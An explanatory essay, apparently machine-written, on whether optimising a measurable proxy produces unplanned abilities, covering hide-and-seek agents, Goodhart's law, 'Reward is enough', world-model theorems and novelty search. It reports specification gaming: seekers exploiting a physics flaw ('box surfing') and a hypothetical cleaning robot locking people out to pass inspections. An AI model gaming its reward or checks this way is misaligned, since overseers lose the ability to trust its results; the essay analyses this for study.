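# Capabilities as a by-product of optimising a measurable proxy

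## The question and its terms

Machine learning is a form of optimisation. Engineers pick a number that a computer can calculate, such as the share of games a program wins or how well it predicts the next word of a text, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the program to improve that number. The finished program can often do things that the number does not measure. Language models, for example, learn mainly by predicting text, but they can also add, translate and write software. Similarly, natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and it has produced eyes and brains.

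People often conflate two questions. The first is whether optimising one simple, measurable quantity can produce advanced abilities that nobody aimed at. The second is whether those abilities, if they arise, serve the purpose for which people chose the quantity. Evidence that the abilities arise doesn't show that they serve that purpose.

Game-playing programs are the plainest examples. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is the best known, but a simulated game of hide-and-seek is easier to follow. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes one built at the AI company OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with fixed walls, two ramps and between three and nine movable boxes. Players can move, grab an object or lock it in place. Each game lasts 240 time steps, and for the first 40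 per cent of them the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, the hiders get +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite score. Players who stray too far outside the play area lose 10 points. Nothing else affects the score, so players earn nothing for touching a box.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together, lock them and shelter behind them. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box across the floor to the shelter, a trick now known as box surfing. The hiders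 then began locking every box before they built. Baker and colleagues had believed that locking the ramps would be the last stage.

### The vocabulary

The *objective* of a training or selection process is the quantity it pushes up or down. In hide-and-seek the objective consists of *reward*, a number that measures how well a learning agent is doing. The *environment* is everything outside the learner that responds to its actions and determines its score. Here that means the walls, the boxes, the simulated physics and the other team. Because the other team was also learning, the hiders' task kept getting harder without anyone editing the game. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For example, a hider that goes unseen after ending up behind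 a box by chance becomes a little more likely to go behind boxes.

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. Given "The capital of France is", for example, the model learns to assign a higher probability to "Paris". RL usually comes later. If training on programming problems also makes the model better at mathematics it never practised, that improvement is called *transfer*. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), transfer makes it possible to train one large model on broad data and then adapt it to many uses, and scale makes such a model powerful.

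A *capability*, or ability, is something a system can do reliably when the situation or an instruction calls for it. "Reliably" needs a careful definition for systems that give a different answer each time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as feasible for a model only if the chance of a correct solution exceeds zero by some fixed margin, which excludes lucky guesses. Showing that an ability is missing is harder. A model with success rate *p* fails 128 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^128, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/128, or 2.3 per cent. So after 128 straight failures, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 2.3 per cent.

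An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody has asked for it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The model still had its other abilities after the developers adapted it for the game.

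A school wants its pupils to understand physics, which is hard to measure, so it sets an exam, which is easy to mark. Understanding is the *intended goal* and the exam score is the *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of something harder to measure. A software company that trains a model to pass automated tests is also using a proxy, since it wants software that works. *Goodhart's law* is the claim that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, traces the law to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975 and lists four mechanisms behind it.

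The law describes a tendency and has exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes the goal *G*, the proxy *M* and the discrepancy between them, and examines what happens to *G* as *M* approaches its maximum. In the "strong" case, the goal falls to its minimum. In the "benign" case, the correlation between goal and proxy falls to zero, so the proxy no longer carries information about the goal, yet the goal still reaches its maximum.

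Box surfing shows why an ability should be judged separately from whether it serves the designers' purpose. Baker and colleagues count it as one of six stages of emergent strategy. Learning it was impressive, because the seekers had to bring an unlocked box to a ramp that the hiders had locked at the edge of the area, then use the two together. But it works only because the simulation lets players move themselves even when they aren't standing on the ground. The researchers list it among the small inaccuracies that their agents exploited, and they call for ways to build environments without such unwanted behaviour. Box surfing raised the seekers' score but taught them rather little about handling physical objects, which was the sort of skill the researchers wanted.

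### What people mean by "emerge"

The hide-and-seek paper, like many other papers, has the word "emergent" in its title. Writers on AI use the word to mean at least three different things.

In the broadest use, an ability is emergent if the training objective does not specify it. The term is usually applied to foundation models, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* defines emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that people also apply the word to everything a language model learns during next-word training. By that definition, nearly all of its abilities are emergent, including unremarkable ones.

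In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) use "emergent" more narrowly, for an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. The standard illustration is three-digit addition in GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) got under 1 per cent of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps really are.

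People also call a capability "emergent" when the model's designers did not foresee it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model's overall prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as developers spend more on training, while a particular skill can appear without warning. They compare this to weather, where the seasonal average is much easier to forecast than the conditions on a particular day. Wei and colleagues tie this unpredictability to size, since an ability that is absent from small models cannot be predicted by extrapolating their performance. But extrapolation is only one way of predicting. Somebody who knew that the training text contained many worked sums might have guessed that a big enough model would learn to add.

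An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not in the others. The hiders' first tactic, running away, is emergent in the broad sense because the reward depends on line of sight and doesn't mention running. But it would not surprise anyone designing a hide-and-seek game, and it appeared at the very start of training, which does not suggest an ability that needs scale. If a laboratory trained a family of models only on graded addition problems, and only the largest got them right, as its engineers had forecast, addition would be emergent by size alone, since it was the objective from the start and surprised nobody. In the language-model literature, *emergent ability* usually has this size-based meaning. A *by-product ability*, by contrast, is one that is not part of the objective and that nobody designed the training to teach.

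In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want to reserve "emergence" for abilities that meet an even stricter standard. The network must succeed at a task and must also have formed a new, compressed internal description that it uses to perform the task and that lets an observer predict its behaviour without tracking every parameter. They observe that a pocket calculator is highly capable, but its functions are engineered and not emergent. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and report that most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested against it. The standard is probably useful for anyone who wants to know what goes on inside a network, but a by-product claim doesn't depend on it, since an ability can be unplanned whatever mechanism produces it.

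### Testing a by-product claim

An ability counts as a by-product only if it is not part of the objective, nobody chose the data or tasks to teach it, and it works outside the training situation. A surprising demonstration is not enough to establish this. Few cases clearly meet all three conditions, and the results for hide-and-seek, for example, are mixed.

The game studied by Baker and colleagues does well on the objective, because it did not explicitly reward tool use, as the designers of earlier work had done. The researchers also ran a comparison that shows how the choice of what to count can build an ability into an objective without anyone quite intending it. They trained other agents on a reward for novelty, which rewarded them for reaching situations they had seldom been in. When the researchers counted only the positions of the boxes as the "situation", the agents moved boxes a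 great deal. When they counted everything the agent could observe, box movement dropped substantially.

The tasks are a weaker point. Baker and colleagues didn't reward ramp use, but they put ramps in the arena and let the agents lock them. They also found that fewer stages appeared when they randomised the environment less, and that details such as the minimum number of long boxes could drastically change how much training the agents needed. It seems fair to say that they built an environment where tools were useful and left the agents to discover this.

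Earlier training can make it even harder to tell whether optimising the proxy produced a capability. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisits hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent that sees the scene in first person, acts by writing short programs and keeps what it learns in a file of skills. The agent arrives at similar tactics quickly, without millions of games of blind exploration. The result is useful, but it is poor evidence that the game produced the tool use, because pretraining text contains many descriptions of forts and ramps and may well include accounts of the 2019 experiment.

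Researchers who train language models on practical tasks face the same difficulty when training and test tasks overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similarities of meaning, because reused items would make a real gain hard to tell from memorisation. Such a check catches copied questions but not training tasks legitimately chosen to teach the skill under test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, is designed to address this. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks in a shared business setting, with the rules scattered over the training tasks and recombined in the test. If the training tasks demonstrated the test procedure outright, an agent might improve merely by reusing a template, and if they were unrelated to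 the test, researchers could learn nothing about the agent from its failure to improve.

To test whether the skills transferred, Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and with the novelty-seekers. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished higher on three of the five, by modest margins. On another task, building a shelter around an object, they reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch, and did so slightly more slowly, despite having built shelters over millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skill was too entangled with the original game to be reused. The agents could build shelters in hide-and-seek, but the evidence doesn't show that they had a general ability to build.

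The same tests apply to much larger claims. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders have to take the developer's word about the objective and the choice of tasks. There is stronger evidence that the skill carries over, because Carlini and colleagues tested the model on flaws that nobody had known about, which it cannot have remembered from its training text. The model may still have learned how to find such flaws from the many published examples, which would make the ability real but somewhat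 less of a by-product.

Four processes provide most of the evidence on both questions. Natural selection raises biological fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, and has no designer whose intentions could explain the result. Competition between firms rewards profit and economic output, although people inside a firm often aim at particular inventions. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting text, and researchers can inspect the objective and, at least in principle, the data. RL with a *verifiable reward*, the newest of the four, uses an automatic check to decide whether the model succeeded, such as running a software test or comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known one.

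## Why one general objective can require many abilities

The hide-and-seek players learned to use boxes and ramps because doing so raised their score, although they earned no points for using either. Four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, think that intelligence in general arises in much the same way. Their main hypothesis, in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*), is that intelligence and the abilities that go with it serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. They also conjecture that a powerful enough RL agent in a rich enough environment would acquire those abilities by trial and error. There is less evidence for this conjecture, which is about whether an agent would learn the abilities, than for the hypothesis, which is about what a high score requires.

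### One reward, many abilities

Researchers have usually set a separate problem for each ability. They studied perception by training programs to label objects, language by working on grammar and sentiment, and social intelligence by looking for equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Silver and colleagues ask whether a single objective could require all these abilities at once.

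In this setting, the agent's own body counts as part of the environment, and the objective is some total of the rewards, such as their sum over a fixed number of steps. The agent has limited memory and must act in real time. For example, if it takes too long to decide whether to run from a lion, the lion attacks.

A squirrel rewarded for keeping its stomach full has to recognise good nuts, pick them up, choose where to store them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. These tasks require perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence, though none of these abilities is part of the reward. Each is also harder than it sounds. Motor control, for example, has to work with nuts of many sizes and shapes, on branches in wind and rain, and in a body that ages and gets injured.

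A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones despite glare and clutter, remember where things are, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade young children to make less mess. The general argument is that the natural world is so complicated that an animal or machine needs a wide range of abilities to do well in it, and the behaviour that earns the most reward must therefore include them.

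Silver and colleagues see two further advantages in looking at abilities this way. First, it explains why an ability exists. An animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, and a picture-labelling test leaves out that reason. Second, it explains how abilities fit together. Engineers who build a vision system and a planning system separately still have to combine them, whereas an agent that developed both for one purpose has already done so.

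"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, as its main example from machines. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, local shapes, tactics and endgames, and used a different technique for each. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward alone, it learned new opening sequences and used local shapes that surprised experts. It also learned to balance influence over open parts of the board against secured territory, a skill that nobody had satisfactorily formalised. It played safe when ahead, which follows fairly directly from the reward. A win by half a point earns the same +1 as a win by fifty, so a player in the lead benefits from giving up points to reduce risk. When DeepMind applied the same method to chess, the program learned other things, such as piece mobility and king safety.

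AlphaZero is a good example of abilities arising as a by-product, because it was not directly rewarded for openings or territory. But Go has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner, and everything the program learned from it was a Go skill. Silver and colleagues also mention agents trained on Atari video game scores, which learned aspects of object recognition and navigation, and robots rewarded for successful grips, which learned to separate one object from a pile and to adjust their grasp. They accept that the environments in all these examples are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

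The hypothesis that maximising one reward can require many abilities is easy to confuse with the older reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, which holds that a numerical reward can represent any goal. The older hypothesis doesn't specify which abilities an agent would need to pursue that goal, and either hypothesis could be true without the other. Even if no numerical reward could represent some human aims, a squirrel might still need all its abilities to get enough to eat. And a designer can easily write a reward for pressing a button, but an agent in a bare room with one button needs almost no intelligence to earn it.

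Silver and colleagues hypothesise that abilities should arise from rewards that people, or nature, chose for other reasons. They call this much stronger than the claim that a trainer can instil an ability by rewarding it directly. For example, someone who wants object recognition could reward correct labels, but the ability would then be part of the objective, not a by-product.

Many different rewards, in many different environments, may yield similar abilities. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this very well, it might have to classify pebbles, travel to beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation. A squirrel that maximised survival time or offspring instead of food would still need to see, move and grasp.

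If that is right, an observer can infer very little about an agent's reward from its abilities. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles, for example, might become able to run a corporation, but it would run it to collect pebbles. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect that an agent's abilities will serve anyone's purpose.

### Objections and replies

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the claim that reward is enough "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He complained that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence for it and keep asserting that it is true because the solutions we observe are consistent with it.

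Some sentences in the paper can be read as circular. Silver and colleagues write, for example, that if an environment needs social intelligence, reward maximisation will produce it. If "needs" means that no agent can get the highest reward without it, this is true by definition, since the best-scoring behaviour must include whatever the best score requires. Describing a squirrel as a reward maximiser has a related weakness, because an observer can nearly always find, after the fact, some reward that the squirrel's behaviour would maximise.

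Apart from the definition, the argument also claims that simple rewards in realistic environments require a wide range of abilities, which could be false. The claim would fail wherever a simple trick earns as much reward as skill does. If round pebbles fell at the agent's feet at a steady rate, collecting them would take some grasping but no knowledge of tides. The kitchen robot is a more troubling case, because Silver and colleagues suggest that people might judge cleanliness by occasional inspection. A robot that locked everyone out of the kitchen would pass every inspection without learning to tell one utensil from another. Anyone who applies the argument therefore has to check that no easier route to the reward exists, and for most of the paper's examples the case rests on plausibility alone.

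That check mostly tests the environment, which raises another objection. The abilities may come mainly from the environment and the learner's built-in structure, with the reward contributing little. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and a procedure for searching ahead through possible moves, as well as a reward. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues saw fewer stages of strategy when they varied the arena less but kept the reward the same.

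Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the speed and extent of learning will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its inductive biases (built-in assumptions that make it favour some solutions over others). They also accept that some knowledge has to be innate. A new-born gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, and a machine's designers would have to supply the equivalent. But Silver and colleagues argue that innate knowledge is not enough in a rich environment. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, and face locusts or war. No brain has room for everything it could need in every possible life, so it has to learn.

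*Reward is Enough* argues that the details of the environment affect which abilities an agent acquires, but not whether it becomes intelligent in some form. It compares this to the human brain, which develops sophisticated abilities in any culture. The comparison seems weak, because all human cultures are rich environments full of other people, and all human brains share a great deal of inherited structure. McGill University lecture slides with the same title as the paper offer "Interaction + Goals are enough" as perhaps a better slogan. This puts more emphasis on the environment, and it is compatible with the original hypothesis, which was about an agent acting in an environment. "Enough" then means that the agent needs no second objective, although the environment and the learner still contribute a lot.

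In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the idea that the reward can be a single number, or scalar. Animals and people have conflicting aims, such as finding food and avoiding pain, and any decision that affects several people has to balance their interests. Vamplew and colleagues would instead make the reward a list of numbers, one for each aim.

Silver and colleagues anticipated conflicting aims and answered that one number can represent a weighted combination of them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums rule out some reasonable compromises. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, each with a score out of 10 for speed and for safety. Route A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, route B scores 0 and 10, and route C scores 4 and 4. Someone who wanted a tolerable amount of both would choose C, but no weighting ranks C first. If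 speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, then A's weighted sum is 10*w* and B's is 10(1 − *w*). One of these is always at least 5, while C's is always 4.

This rules out weighted sums but not other formulas, since a reward equal to the lower of the two scores would select C. Vamplew and colleagues give a harder case, lexicographic ordering, in which even the smallest gain in safety outranks any gain in speed. No single number can represent that ordering if both quantities vary continuously, but if the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, multiplying safety by 11 and adding speed reproduces it. Sensors and computers have finite precision, so this limit probably matters less in practice than the difficulty of choosing the right formula in advance.

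They also argue that if a robot's owner starts to care more about safety, an agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can adjust almost at once. An agent that has learned only from a combined score can't separate the two, so it has to learn again.

Vamplew and colleagues agree with Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, and that it is enough for agents to develop and use a language. But they doubt that it can account for all the ways people use language, such as trying to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust. Silver and colleagues could answer that an agent that plans far enough ahead would already take lost trust into account, because people who distrust it will help it less later.

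The biological evidence poses problems for both sides. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have many drives, which work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and even salt intake depends on separate signals from taste, ingestion and the concentration of the blood. A squirrel therefore does not really maximise one internal reward. But Vamplew and colleagues also say that evolution, which produced those drives, optimises for a single objective, reproductive fitness. If so, optimising one quantity can produce an agent that balances several, and their criticism applies mainly to the narrower claim that the agent's own motivation must be a single number. They add that even where a scalar reward is sufficient, it makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely. This is a reason not to use one, but it does not weaken the claim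 about abilities.

The paper's largest gap is that it gives no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent would need to learn. It also notes that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Silver and colleagues answer the worry that a single number carries too little information to learn from by saying that an agent can learn from much more than the number. It can learn which observations tend to come before reward and treat them as early signals of success, learn to predict what it will observe and use those predictions to plan, and watch other agents. Silver and colleagues say that how to do any of this efficiently is the central question of RL research, and they leave it to that research.

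"Reward is enough" (2021) argues that learning to predict observations may help an agent to understand its experience, but that prediction alone gives it no principle for choosing actions. The paper also argues that learning from recorded data works only for problems that the data have largely solved already. For example, a huge collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Language models have since learned a great deal from recorded text, so data may be able to teach more than the paper supposed, leaving less for an agent to find out for itself.

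### A theorem about world models

For most abilities, the claim that success requires them rests on examples like the squirrel, but there is a proof for one ability, knowing how the world responds to one's actions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because the world is its own best model and a robot can simply look at it. A world model here is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. For each state, action and possible next state, *P* is the probability that the action leads from the first state to the second. Anyone who knew all these probabilities could simulate the environment.

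The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives goals as instructions. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually, and more complex goals chain these in order or join them with "or". The *goal depth* *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain. For example, "Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3.

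The *failure rate* *d* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With *d* = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth *n*. If bad luck limits the best possible agent to a 60 per cent success rate on some goal, the agent needs a success rate of at least 54 per cent on that goal.

Given such an agent, an observer who sets it goals and watches what it does can estimate every transition probability, with an error of at most

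√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) ).

In effect, the method offers the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a certain lever opens a hatch. The agent gets a goal that it can meet in two ways, both of which require pulling the lever 20 times. If its first action is *a*, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most *k* times. If its first action is *b*, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than *k* times. The first action therefore shows which bet the agent treats as better. The observer repeats this for each value of *k*. "More than *k*" is the better bet only when *k* is small, so the agent switches from *b* to *a* at some point as *k* increases.

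A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings. If the hatch opens 30 per cent of the time, 20 pulls produce five openings or fewer with probability 0.42, and six or fewer with probability 0.61. The agent therefore switches at *k* = 6, and the observer divides 6 by 20 to get the correct probability, 0.3. A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. With *d* = 0.4, it could switch anywhere from *k* = 5 to *k* = 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35. Each pull counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching and pulling the lever and one for the outcome. The initial choice adds one more, so a bet on 20 pulls has a depth of 41.

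The bound gives these values:

| True probability *P* | Failure rate *d* | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.007 |

Making the goals about ten times as deep cuts the error to roughly a third. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so on goals of depth 501, must still contain an estimate of a 50 per cent probability that is accurate to within 0.1. For an event with a probability of 1 per cent, however, the possible error at depth 51 is twice the probability, so an agent could meet the standard and still estimate the event's probability as zero.

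A second theorem from Richens and colleagues explains why depth matters. An agent whose goals all concern the next step can act perfectly without a world model. Faced with two doors, it has to know which is more likely to lead where it wants to go, but not how likely. If all actions lead to the desired state with the same probability, every choice is optimal, and an observer can't infer from the agent's behaviour whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. Long chains of sub-goals require more precise knowledge, because an agent that has to judge whether a door is more likely to open at most six times in twenty tries or at least seven needs to have the probability nearly right.

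People have long cited an older result, the good regulator theorem, for a similar conclusion. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. According to Richens and colleagues, it proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby treat that fixed pattern of responses as the model. But a pattern that assigns the same action to every state would also qualify, so a heater that is always on would count as a model of the room even though it contains no information about it.

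Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, each with at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, ten agents for each amount, then questioned them with a simpler set of bets at depths from 10 to 600. For the agents with the most experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. Questions deeper than about 100 made little difference, presumably because the observer had by then recovered nearly everything the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

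The method worked well even though the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. However, the experiment doesn't test whether pursuing goals produces a world model, because Richens and colleagues designed the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The questioning procedure had no access to that model, so the result shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one.

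Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions. The first proof requires an agent that never acts at random. Cifuentes allows random choices as long as the failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because each bet has two sides, so an agent that knew nothing could toss a coin each time and still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent. Allowing randomness loosens the bound on the error. For *P* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and a depth of 501, the bound rises from 0.033 to about 0.046.

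Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The observer can ask the agent to choose between seeing the hatch open once and seeing it stay shut several times in a row. If it opens 30 per cent of the time, one opening (0.30) is less likely than three failures to open in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). If the agent chooses perfectly, the observer can work out from those two choices that the true probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

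The other extension covers agents that cannot fully observe which state they are in. The theorem holds even when every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Nothing penalises it for taking a long time, so after its first action it can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It only has to get the first action right, which is a bet that requires the hidden probability. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations. Goals of that kind seem closer to what a robot with a camera would face, so the extension is less reassuring about real agents than its title suggests.

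### From a world model back to a single reward

Richens and colleagues think their theorem could help explain by-product abilities. The proof only requires an agent to be competent at a small set of either-or bets, but the agent's choices in those bets contain enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. Training on a few simple tasks could therefore give an agent knowledge that is useful for many tasks it wasn't trained on. Other researchers have looked for models of the environment inside language models, with some success.

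However, the theorem establishes only that the information is present in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say plainly that it does not show the agent using that information to plan. For example, an agent could consist of an enormous table listing the right action for every history and every goal of certain kinds. An observer could work out the transition probabilities from the table, so the theorem would apply, but the agent would do no planning and would be helpless if given any other kind of goal.

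The model may also lack information about causes. If two features of the world change together at each step, an agent can predict both perfectly, and achieve every goal that involves them, without knowing which one drives the other. It would need that knowledge in a new environment where the link no longer held. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

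The bigger limitation is that the theorem applies to an agent that already achieves many multi-step goals, and shows what that agent must contain. Silver and colleagues begin with a reward and hope to end up with such an agent. Their squirrel has a single reward and gets no instructions. Joining the two arguments would require a proof that pursuing one reward makes an agent competent at a wide range of sub-goals. Silver and colleagues believe that it does, since hunger will lead an animal to forage, fight and flee, and each of these is a goal in its own right, but they have only examples. Even a perfect maximiser of one reward might be competent only at the sub-goals that come up along the way. A pebble collector, for example, could have an excellent model of beaches and a very poor one of mountains.

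Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to achieve long chains of goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If the data are too scarce or the system is too unpredictable for anyone to learn such a model, no choice of reward can guarantee that an agent will succeed at those goals.

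## When optimising a measure fails to find an ability

A high score can depend on an ability that the learner never finds. Optimisation usually tries small variations on the current program, keeps the ones that score better and starts again from those. It can build up a complicated ability if each step towards that ability raises the score. But it doesn't favour steps that leave the score unchanged, and it discards steps that lower it.

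An objective is *deceptive* when following it leads the search away from the solution. A Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that holds a finger in each end, is a simple example. Pulling your fingers apart, the obvious way to try to get free, tightens the tube. You first have to push them together, which seems to take you further from getting free.

### Searching for novelty

Suppose a robot's score in a maze depends on its final straight-line distance from the exit. A robot that follows a corridor towards the exit and stops at a dead end near it scores well. If the real route first leads away from the exit, a robot that has learned only the first few turns scores worse than the one stopped at the dead end, so selection removes it.

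Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with a simulated robot steered by a small neural network. They bred the networks with an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which copies high-scoring networks with random changes and gradually adds connections. In some runs the score was closeness to the exit, and in others it was a random number. In the rest it was *novelty*, which measures how far a robot finished from the places where other robots had finished:

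ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest finishing points from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared, and dist is the squared distance. A robot that stops in a crowded corner scores close to zero. The formula does not include the exit, which Lehman and Stanley used only to check whether a robot had solved the maze.

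| Map | Runs per method | Solved, rewarding closeness | Solved, rewarding novelty | Solved, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 2 | 5 | not run |

On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random. On the medium map, it always succeeded but needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 when rewarding novelty.

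Lehman and Stanley also evolved a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Across 50 runs, the robots selected for novelty averaged 4.04 metres, while those selected for distance averaged 2.88. The best walks were 13.7 metres and 6.8 metres respectively. Walking needs a rhythm, but a robot that starts to swing its legs rhythmically usually falls over, so a score for distance penalises the beginnings of a good walk. More than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance settled on movements of fewer than four steps.

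In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue from these results that the more ambitious a goal is, the less information a score for approaching it gives about which way to search. They even wonder whether pursuing an objective sometimes prevents a search from achieving anything remarkable. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because Lehman and Stanley deliberately built misleading dead ends into the mazes, and neither task is very ambitious. They themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better.

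On the map with two walls missing, robots could score as novel by wandering in new directions across the empty space outside, which taught them nothing about mazes. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in tasks such as classifying patterns, where no walls or laws of physics restrict what a program can do. Writing software is probably similar, since there are endless ways to write a new program that does nothing useful.

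In novelty search, someone also has to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's finishing point, which suits a maze well because a search that spreads robots over the whole maze will come across the exit. When they instead treated two robots as alike if they finished equally far from the exit, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because a robot on the right route could look the same as one in a dead end. By contrast, recording 200 positions along each robot's path made no significant difference. Novelty is itself an objective, because selection increases it, so Lehman and Stanley replaced the obvious objective with one that happened to reward the intermediate steps.

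### Rewarding the simpler steps

A designer who knows some of the steps can reward them directly. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The first organism had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Its descendants ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if they performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits.

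The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing it multiplied an organism's speed by 32, while performing either of the two easiest functions doubled it. The organisms had only one logical instruction, *nand*, which returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. EQU requires at least five *nand* instructions, combined with other instructions in the right order.

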